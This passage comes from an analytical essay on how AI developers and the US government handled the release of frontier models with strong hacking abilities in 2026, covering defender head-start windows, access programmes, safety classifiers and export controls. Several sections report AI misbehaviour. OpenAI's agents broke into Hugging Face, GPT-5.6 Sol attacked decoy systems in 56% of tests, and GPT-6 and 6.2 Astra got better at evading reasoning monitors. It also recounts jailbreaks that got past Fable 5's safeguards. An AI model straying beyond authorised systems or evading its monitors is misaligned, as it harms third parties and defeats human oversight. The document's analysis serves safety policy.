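| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

These percentages depend on estimated success rates, so they are not the chance that a head start is the best policy in the real world. The estimates came from five "experts", all of them OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Each used test results to estimate how often each model would succeed at each step in a week. The random draws reflect how much the five estimates differed, but copies of one model can easily make the same mistake.

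The loss from delay is even harder to estimate. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they set it at 0.05 units a week, one twentieth of the weekly damage from a single unpatched flaw. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. That saved 3.48 units compared with public release and lost 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units to delay, for a net gain of 2.28. If the loss from delay were more than about 0.145 units a week, a 24-week head start would lose more than it saved. A shorter one could still be worthwhile, and some head start remained best at every rate of loss they examined for this upgrade. The results therefore support giving defenders a head start more strongly than they support any particular length.

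The game also simplifies the people involved. Its attacker wants only to do damage, so the harm looks worse than it would if the attacker were a gang with costs to cover. Its defender can see everything the attacker does, which no hospital can. There is only one defender, so nobody has to decide which defenders get the model. The game also assumes that the attacker can't get the new model, or anything like it, until the laboratory releases it, and this is the assumption most favourable to a window.

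### Whether defenders finish in time

Commey's welfare model drops that last assumption. Selected defenders get the model at once but are protected only when they finish deploying their repairs, which happens at a yearly rate μ. Attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the public release comes after τ years. The head start works only if the defenders finish before both of those events, and the chance of that is

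μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat the attackers' search if the window never closes. The term in brackets lowers that chance because the window ends at public release. Commey's baseline rates are 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers. With a one-year window, the chance is 0.725 × 0.968, or about 70%. If the defenders' rate is 0.5 and the attackers' rate is 4, the chance falls to about 11%.

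| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 3 months | 42% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 60% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1 year | 70% |
| 2.4 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 43% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |

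At the baseline rates, even an endless window would raise the chance only from 70% to 72%. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise it to 80% with a six-month window. In the last row, extending the window is almost useless because attackers will usually have a substitute long before defenders are ready.

Nobody has measured these rates for Mythos Preview. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. A patch can take half a year to reach most of a company's machines, so the fifth row may be more accurate than the third. A software maker that repairs its own code before selling it could do much better.

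In Commey's baseline calculation, the best window is 1.72 years, but he capped the window at two years and advises against reading that length as a recommendation. He would tie the end of the window to what defenders have done, such as testing patches and covering the open-source software that others depend on. A security-first official would welcome that rule, but a utilitarian would also want a final date, because the rule rewards slow defenders with more time and software makers need a deadline for the reasons set out in the disclosure model.

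### How the programmes choose defenders

Differential access means giving defenders more access to an ability than attackers get. A developer can do this in three ways. It can promote access to low-risk abilities by opening the model to everyone and encouraging defenders to adopt it. It can manage access to riskier abilities by vetting users and controlling what each may do. It can deny access to the most dangerous abilities by default and admit only a few defenders.

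Whether to grant early access depends on the defender as well as the model. A developer looks for organisations whose failure would hurt many others and which can keep the model secure. A large cloud company meets both criteria, but a hospital may be unable to secure the model, so a strict security requirement can exclude the organisations that need the model most. The developer or a government could still help the hospital by running the model itself to test the hospital's network.

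Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners, which was close to denial by default. In June 2026 Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose them mainly for their reach, estimating that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities. The roughly 200 partners were at most 0.2% of that group.

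Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026) reports that thousands of developers could use OpenAI's security model that spring, while Anthropic limited access to a select group. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. An ordinary customer who asks for an exploit for a published flaw gets a refusal or safer advice. A vetted defender gets a working exploit to test on their own system. Only users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, who face stricter checks, can have the model try the exploit on a live server. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less, so it allows more requests but isn't much more capable.

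In August OpenAI reorganised these levels under its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from the general model, while Daybreak Red offers a model trained for security work. Applicants for either must prove their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements. Individuals also need a hardware security key. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the Red model carried out 95% of requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together. Blue carried out 2%, barely more than the 1.5% for ordinary customers.

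OpenAI widened access to Daybreak days after it postponed GPT-6 Astra, which had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra came out about four weeks later. The wider access covered GPT-5.6 models, so most defenders spent those weeks preparing with a weaker model than Astra.

The order was different in November, when a limited number of Daybreak Red customers were the first to get GPT-6 Cyber, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. The selected defenders therefore have a better model than the public, the kind of gap that helped defenders in Landolt and colleagues' game. If OpenAI repeats this with each generation, the same organisations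 could keep that advantage indefinitely.

Anthropic has also shown that a developer can end the early-access period for some abilities before others. On 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, it released a public version called Fable 5. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity and other risky subjects to an older model. The public could use the new model for ordinary work, while its strongest cyber abilities remained limited to those with early access. This removes much of the downside of delay, as long as the filters that redirect risky requests work.

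### Defenders who have to wait

An early-access period gives selected organisations a better model and keeps that model from attackers. Organisations without early access get only the second benefit. When the period ends, a hospital that was left out gets the model on the same day as an extortion gang, and starts a race against attackers that defenders tend to lose.

Outsiders do benefit from repairs to shared software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a clinic in Nairobi gets the new version too. But suppose the clinic runs twenty programs, fourteen from companies with early access and six from small local firms without it. Early access can make the fourteen safer, but an attacker can still get in through any one of the other six.

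Small organisations often struggle to use a model even when they have access to it. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of essential services have long lacked the money, staff and time for security. In September OpenAI offered $1 billion of help over six months to these operators, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the sum is credit for OpenAI's own products, accompanied by training and technical support. A water company can use the credit to find flaws in its old software, but not to pay a technician's salary.

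Another approach is to give the model to a company that already protects the hospital. OpenAI has admitted security and consulting firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture as partners, and they use its models on their customers' systems. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the partner, not the customer. A hospital that can afford the partner can then benefit without guarding the model or hiring people to run it.

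OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a service for open-source maintainers that checks findings and writes patches before asking a maintainer to look at them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues found in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, or 69%. This uses volunteers' time much better than sending them unchecked reports, though 65 projects are a tiny part of all open-source software.

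Organisations in poorer countries are in the weakest position. OpenAI began its $1 billion offer in the United States and planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks. The following week, it promised to admit every verified government body to Daybreak Blue at half price under a programme for American public agencies. The Stimson Center points out that many countries outside the West prefer open models, which cost less and are easier to adapt to local needs. It also warns that if a country relies on American hosted models, the US government can cut off its access at any time. A health ministry could reasonably choose a weaker open model because nobody can switch it off.

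### Who controls admission

A company that gives defenders early access decides which of its customers' competitors, and which countries, get protected first. The Stimson Center argues that this concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies, and that work on restricting access takes money and attention away from repairing systems. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, the first model of its kind, but objects to treating restriction as the lasting answer.

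The two formal models describe opposite risks from a company's self-interest. Landolt and colleagues warn that a laboratory may end the window too early because waiting loses it sales. Commey warns that it may restrict access too much because controlled access protects its subscription income and gives it data about its users. The same company could make both mistakes by opening hosted sales to the public before defenders are ready, then keeping the weights closed long after publishing them would do more good than harm.

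A dispute over Daybreak in the autumn showed how much defenders depend on the company that admits them. OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some members feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. Johnson reports that OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Some monitoring is hard to avoid, since it is what makes hosted access safer than a downloaded model. But a defender who objects to the terms can't get the same ability elsewhere during the early-access period.

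### When access leaks

Giving defenders early access protects nobody if attackers also have access during that period. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used details that hackers had obtained in an earlier breach at another company to guess where to find the model. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

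Commey's formula leaves out leaks by the chosen defenders, but it can be used to estimate how much they might matter. Suppose each admitted organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker in. Fifty organisations would then add about 0.5 to the attackers' yearly rate of 0.95, and 200 would add 2. At the baseline speed of deployment, a given defender's chance of finishing first within a year would fall from 70% to 62% with 50 organisations and to 46% with 200.

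Even so, the larger group protects more organisations, about 91 on average compared with 31. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak reason to keep a programme small if the newcomers have important systems to repair, and a better reason to require secure logins and close monitoring before admitting anyone. The calculation also overstates the risk for a hosted model, because it assumes that an attacker who gains access keeps it, whereas a developer who notices can cut off the account. If a defender leaked a downloaded copy, defenders would permanently lose their head start.

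An honest defender can cause harm too. The models in these programmes run with fewer safeguards, and an agent told to test one company's network may enter another's, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident so that it would stay within the systems its user names. OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to run such work in environments isolated from the open internet. A small hospital is less likely than a security company to have such an environment, which is another reason to let the security company run the model on the hospital's behalf.

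## When one ability serves both repair and attack

Vetting controls who may use a dangerous ability. Developers would need much less vetting if a model could repair software without also being able to attack it. An ability is separable to the extent that a developer can release the useful part and withhold the harmful part. Developers have tried to divide cyber abilities by user, task and target, but each method leaves some overlap between useful and harmful uses.

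### By user, task or target

Developers can separate repair from attack by user, giving the ability to defenders and withholding it from attackers. If a hospital technician proves their identity and employer, the developer learns a good deal about why they want to find flaws, but not whether someone has since stolen their password. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This method doesn't require honest users to apply for access, but it works only against attackers who have already attracted attention.

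Separation by task allows work that helps defenders and refuses work that helps attackers, but some work helps both. Suppose the technician wants to repair the flaw in the hospital's records program. The model first has to find the flaw, as an attacker would. After writing the patch, a careful programmer adds a test to check that the new version can handle the input that broke the old one. Anyone who reads the test can see where the flaw was and how to trigger it in unpatched copies of the program.

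The test still falls short of a complete attack, because turning an input that crashes a program into one that lets an intruder copy patient records may take much more work. A developer can therefore allow the model to prove that a flaw exists but not to build an exploit that takes control. OpenAI separates its two vetted tiers in roughly this way. Daybreak Blue covers finding flaws and checking patches, and Daybreak Red adds checking exploits.

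Letting a model find flaws but not write exploits makes defenders' work harder, because a working exploit is the best evidence that a flaw is serious, and maintainers with hundreds of reports want that evidence. The restriction also stops some attackers better than others. An amateur who learns where a flaw is may not know how to exploit it, but a state's hackers can build the exploit themselves.

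Separation by target lets people use the ability only on systems they own or have permission to test. The technician may test their own hospital's network but not the one at the hospital across town. This works fairly well for live systems, because breaking into someone else's computer is a separate act that the model can refuse. It works badly for shared software, because if both hospitals run the same records program, both copies have the same flaws, and an extortion gang can get its own copy to examine.

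The model also has to stay within the boundary. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company gave models very hard exploit-building tasks with decoy systems nearby, to test whether they would attack the decoys instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to stay within such limits, never did.

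That training helps against a model that strays, but not against a user who lies about which systems they may test. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that OpenAI recommends security teams themselves define which systems and actions are authorised, so how well the limit works depends on the team that sets it.

Whole fields are easier to separate than tasks within a field. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let some biomedical researchers use the model without its biology safeguards while keeping the cyber safeguards on, which few biologists would notice. But all of these divisions work only while the developer controls the model. AISI regards hacking ability as a by-product of better coding and reasoning, so a developer can't easily train a model that codes and reasons well but can't hack, and anyone who steals the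 weights gets the hacking ability too.

### How each framework judges a leaky filter

Suppose a model receives a million security requests, and 1,000 of them come from attackers. A filter stops 95% of the attackers' requests but also 10% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 99,900 legitimate ones, or about 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one. A utilitarian would keep the filter if blocking a harmful request prevents more than 105 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one causes. If a better filter caught as many attackers but blocked only 4% of legitimate requests, the ratio would fall to about 42.

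The same reasoning gives a rule for a single request. Let p be the chance that it comes from an attacker, H the harm that blocking an attacker prevents, and B the benefit lost by blocking a legitimate user. Blocking is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If helping an attacker does 99 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate user, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of coming from an attacker. Nearly everyone blocked near that threshold will be innocent. The developer can reduce the harm to them by sending blocked users to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If that halves the harm of blocking a legitimate user, the threshold drops to about 0.5%, so a better alternative justifies a stricter filter. This holds only if the weaker model gives attackers little help.

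A security-first official judges a release by the harm that gets past its safeguards. In the worked example, full release added 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and the ceiling on added risk was 0.1 points. Safeguards would have to remove at least four fifths of the added risk before the official could approve the release. The 99,900 blocked requests would not count against the release.

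But this official has a reason to care about blocked work if some of it was repair. Suppose a strict filter lets through 0.03 points of risk. A looser one lets through 0.05 but also allows repairs that remove 0.04, for a net increase of 0.01. The public is safer with the looser filter, so someone who judges filters only by the risk they let through would choose the wrong one.

### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

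On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead if a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners.

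Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average is a poor measure of how much they hindered defenders. If 4% of sessions were security work and the classifiers interrupted all of them, along with 1% of everything else, the total would still be just under 5%. Axios reported in August that many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

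The classifiers did well in tests before launch. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when Anthropic switched off the weaker model and did not try to evade the safeguards. Testers in an external programme that paid people to find weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

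Three days after the launch, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, according to the Stimson Center. The government's response led Anthropic to suspend the model until 1 July, when it returned with a classifier to block the technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier works in over 99% of cases. A thousand hours of testing had missed a jailbreak that somebody else found within days. A security-first official would therefore want the leakage measured before launch to be below the limit by some margin.

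The safeguards also have drawbacks for people whose requests go through. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data. At first it did not tell users when the distillation safeguard had switched them to the weaker model. After researchers objected, it apologised and made the switch visible two days after launch. Such notices matter for security work because a programmer who doesn't know that a weaker model checked their code may trust the result too much.

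The next version, Fable 5.1, showed directly how much ordinary work suffers from the safeguards. It has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a 5.1-point gap in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through typed computer commands. Cyber safeguards caused this loss even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Typed commands may look more like hacking than most office work does, so writers and accountants probably lose less.

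| Date in 2026 | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Cyber requests and most biology requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July | Fable 5, restored | New cyber classifier |
| 7 August | Fable 5, updated | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Wider cyber safety margin, but fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

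The safety margin consists of requests that are probably harmless but close enough to dangerous ones that the classifier blocks them anyway. Anthropic widened it for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking, and acknowledged that this would block some harmless uses. The classifiers still produced fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch because they were better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

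*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% with Fable 5.2 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, a utilitarian should welcome the change and a security-first official has no reason to object. But a filter can block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because it has become more lenient. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests each version stops.

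Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit generation and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a network with its owner's permission. Cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they did two versions of Fable ago. How much a defender loses depends on how much worse the substitute is. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. The gap may be larger for undiscovered flaws. Anthropic says a security firm reported that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

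Business customers who haven't passed the vetting for Mythos can get some of this ability back by using Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a scanning service. The service combines separation by task with separation by target. It suits a company that writes its own software, but a hospital that bought its records program may not have the code to scan.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

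OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, sets capability levels that require precautions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and a model reaches it by meeting either one:

- With no person involved, it can find zero-days of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them.
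- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, meaning well-protected ones.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and by 1 September it had decided that the model had. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component that runs programs inside web browsers. During that test Astra found and used two zero-days. In assessments by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and, in a separate attack, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

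OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. At launch, Astra could do defensive tasks such as secure code review but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and vetted defenders were to get access later.

On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of its earlier level. If risk in the worked example is proportional to the share that gets through, the 0.5 points added by full release would shrink to about 0.2 with Sol's refusals, which is above the ceiling of 0.1, and to about 0.04 with Astra's, which is below it.

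Risk probably won't fall in proportion to the refusal rate, because the attackers who get past refusals may be the most capable. Suppose 30% of the risk comes from attackers whom refusals never stop. Astra's refusals would then leave 0.15 points of risk from those attackers and 0.03 from everyone else, and the release would fail. But the 91.5% measures only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers, looks for patterns across conversations and acts against abusive accounts, so the share of attackers who succeed should be lower than the test suggests. Both corrections could be large, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to determine whether the model passes.

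OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could also affect long-running tasks and tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may get the chance to review a flagged action and continue, but a task that a company runs through its own software stops. A company whose overnight job stops after nine hours loses more than a Fable user who gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

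The ability that the safeguards restrict has since grown. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in AISI's Zero Energy tests for less than half what it cost GPT-6 Astra. A request that slips through can therefore do more damage for the same money, so safeguards that were just good enough in September would have to improve to keep the risk from rising.

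One safeguard has also become less dependable. OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning to catch unauthorised actions. It found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly in tests that told the model to evade the monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). This matters more when a model acts on its own than when a criminal asks it for an exploit, because other safeguards check the criminal's request.

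### Why "Critical" did not mean a ban

Under OpenAI's framework, a "Critical" rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, but does not automatically bar a model's release. When OpenAI could not yet rule out that rating for Astra, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. It released Astra after concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm."

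A capability threshold describes only what a model can do, but a release rule also has to account for who could use the ability, what the safeguards would stop and what attackers could get elsewhere. Suppose one company offers a Critical model through its own servers with strong safeguards, and another publishes the weights of a model just below Critical. The second release could easily add more risk, because nobody can monitor how the weights are used or withdraw them. If somebody published a model as capable as Astra, Astra would still be Critical, but offering it to the public would add much less risk than before.

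The threshold also concerns attacks on well-protected systems. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below it, at "High". A model below the threshold may still be able to break into a hospital with outdated software, and Britain's NCSC has seen attackers do real damage with cheap open models. A utilitarian worried about thousands of small attacks could therefore want stricter safeguards on a High model than a limit meant to prevent catastrophe would require.

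Capability thresholds are still useful to both frameworks, because a developer can test an ability before anyone outside has used it. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof, which is close to the security-first presumption against release. The second judgement, about whether the safeguards are sufficient, is weaker. OpenAI did not quantify any remaining risk in its announcement, so outsiders can't check whether a stricter limit would have stopped the release. OpenAI also makes this judgement itself and earns money from the release.

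Even the first judgement can be vague. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows what test result would have crossed the threshold. If a developer decides which results count as crossing the threshold after seeing them, the threshold does little to limit the developer.

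### Why biology calls for more restriction

Biological research has the same overlap between useful and harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the germ the vaccine protects against. A request for help with that work can look the same whether it comes from a vaccine maker or someone planning an attack.

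The defences are very different, however. A software maker can sometimes patch a flaw within days, test the patch on as many copies as it likes and send it to every user at once. Many users install it late, as English hospitals did before WannaCry, but the repair exists and costs almost nothing to copy. A new vaccine, by contrast, has to go through laboratories, trials and factories before someone can give it to each person. The first Covid-19 vaccines were extraordinarily fast, but they still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, and millions of people caught the disease in the meantime.

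Broad access therefore adds less defence in biology than in software. Any programmer with a flaw-finding model can repair their own code, so the number of defenders grows with the number of users. Far fewer organisations can turn a biological finding into a medicine, and a developer can identify most of them. Suppose vetted access reaches organisations that would do 90% of the defensive work in biology but only 20% of it in software. Opening the model to everyone would then add the remaining 10% in biology and 80% in software, but it would also give every attacker access in both fields.

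The filter rule leads to the same conclusion. When the harm was 99 times as large as the benefit lost, the developer blocked requests that had more than a 1% chance of coming from an attacker. If the harm is 9,999 times as large, the threshold drops to one in 10,000. A utilitarian would then block nearly every professional request from an unvetted user. A security-first official reaches the same policy because almost any leak could exceed the limit. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still have biological and chemical weapons programmes, so the official has to consider well-funded attackers as well as lone ones.

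Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it thought misuse could be catastrophic, and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with the help of experts and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The full model could then help people with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and help doctors with more of their clinical work. Utilitarian and security-first reasoning both support allowing these uses, because they benefit millions of people and are of little help to an attacker.

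Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional drug development. The loss may be large. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had helped its own experts do parts of drug design about ten times as fast, and that one study had found strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. These are early results from the company that sells the model, and a candidate is still years away from being a medicine. But if the gains are real, patients will be worse off for every month that researchers can't use the model.

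Vetting can recover much of that loss. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Utilitarians and security-first officials would still disagree about some applicants, such as a small university laboratory that studies a neglected disease but has weak computer security. A utilitarian would admit the laboratory if the expected medical benefit outweighed the added risk, while a security-first official would require it to fix its security first.

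## Whether governments should control release

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic did the same for Fable 5. Many people would rather have a government decide. Arguments about this often confuse what standard a release should meet with who should apply it. Governments and companies can each use either utilitarian or security-first reasoning. Many governments reason as utilitarians when they compare the costs and benefits of power stations, and OpenAI put security first when it delayed parts of Astra's development until it had stronger safeguards. Someone who wants a strict limit on risk therefore still has to explain why officials should enforce it, and someone who wants to count every benefit may think officials would count them more fairly than companies do.

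In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, one already in public use, and Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide. This is the clearest example so far of a government overruling a developer's decision to release a model.

### From voluntary review to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether its new model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the NSA director sets using classified tests. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Those 30 days come before any defender-first window, so the public may wait much longer. The order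 states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

Trump had cancelled an earlier signing in May, about three hours before the ceremony. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, his former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned him that morning to say that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that having no settled process was more dangerous. They warned that when a dangerous model came out, the country would have to rely on "whatever a White House under immense political pressure can cook up." Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the order Trump eventually signed was nearly identical to a leaked draft of the May version.

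Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June, a week after the signing and almost two months before the agencies had to finish designing the review. It had let the government help test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Within three days of the launch, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of them.

Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered people abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026)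 describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use.

A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It did not exempt Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

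*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change, and the second ground could cover almost anything.

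According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". So within a month of an order that disclaimed any licensing, Anthropic needed official approval to put a model back on sale.

### What the government feared

The public learned much of what it knew about the government's reasons from a post by Sacks. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

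Anthropic disputed the danger and the procedure. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Someone familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model. The government did not publish the letter at the time, and Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials, so outsiders could not check whether Amodei had refused a reasonable request or questioned a vague one.

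Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributed this suspicion to the White House, citing one unnamed person. It was plausible, since outsiders had reportedly got into Mythos Preview in April. But it was unclear which group this was, how it had got in, or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised the subject in their talks about the controls.

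The letter's legal basis fits this kind of worry. Mayer Brown says the department relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule requires only an unacceptable risk of diversion, so the department didn't need to prove that anyone in China already had the model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from its full hacking ability. Amazon found one gap in them within days of the launch, and the possibility of larger ones gave officials a better argument than the bypass itself. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards mattered more than the same gap in a weaker model's, even if the first people to use it got nothing unusual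 from it.

This argument makes the end of the episode harder to explain. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique but did not change the model behind it. Perhaps two weeks of testing had reassured officials about the other safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when the government restricted the model.

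### The security experts' open letter

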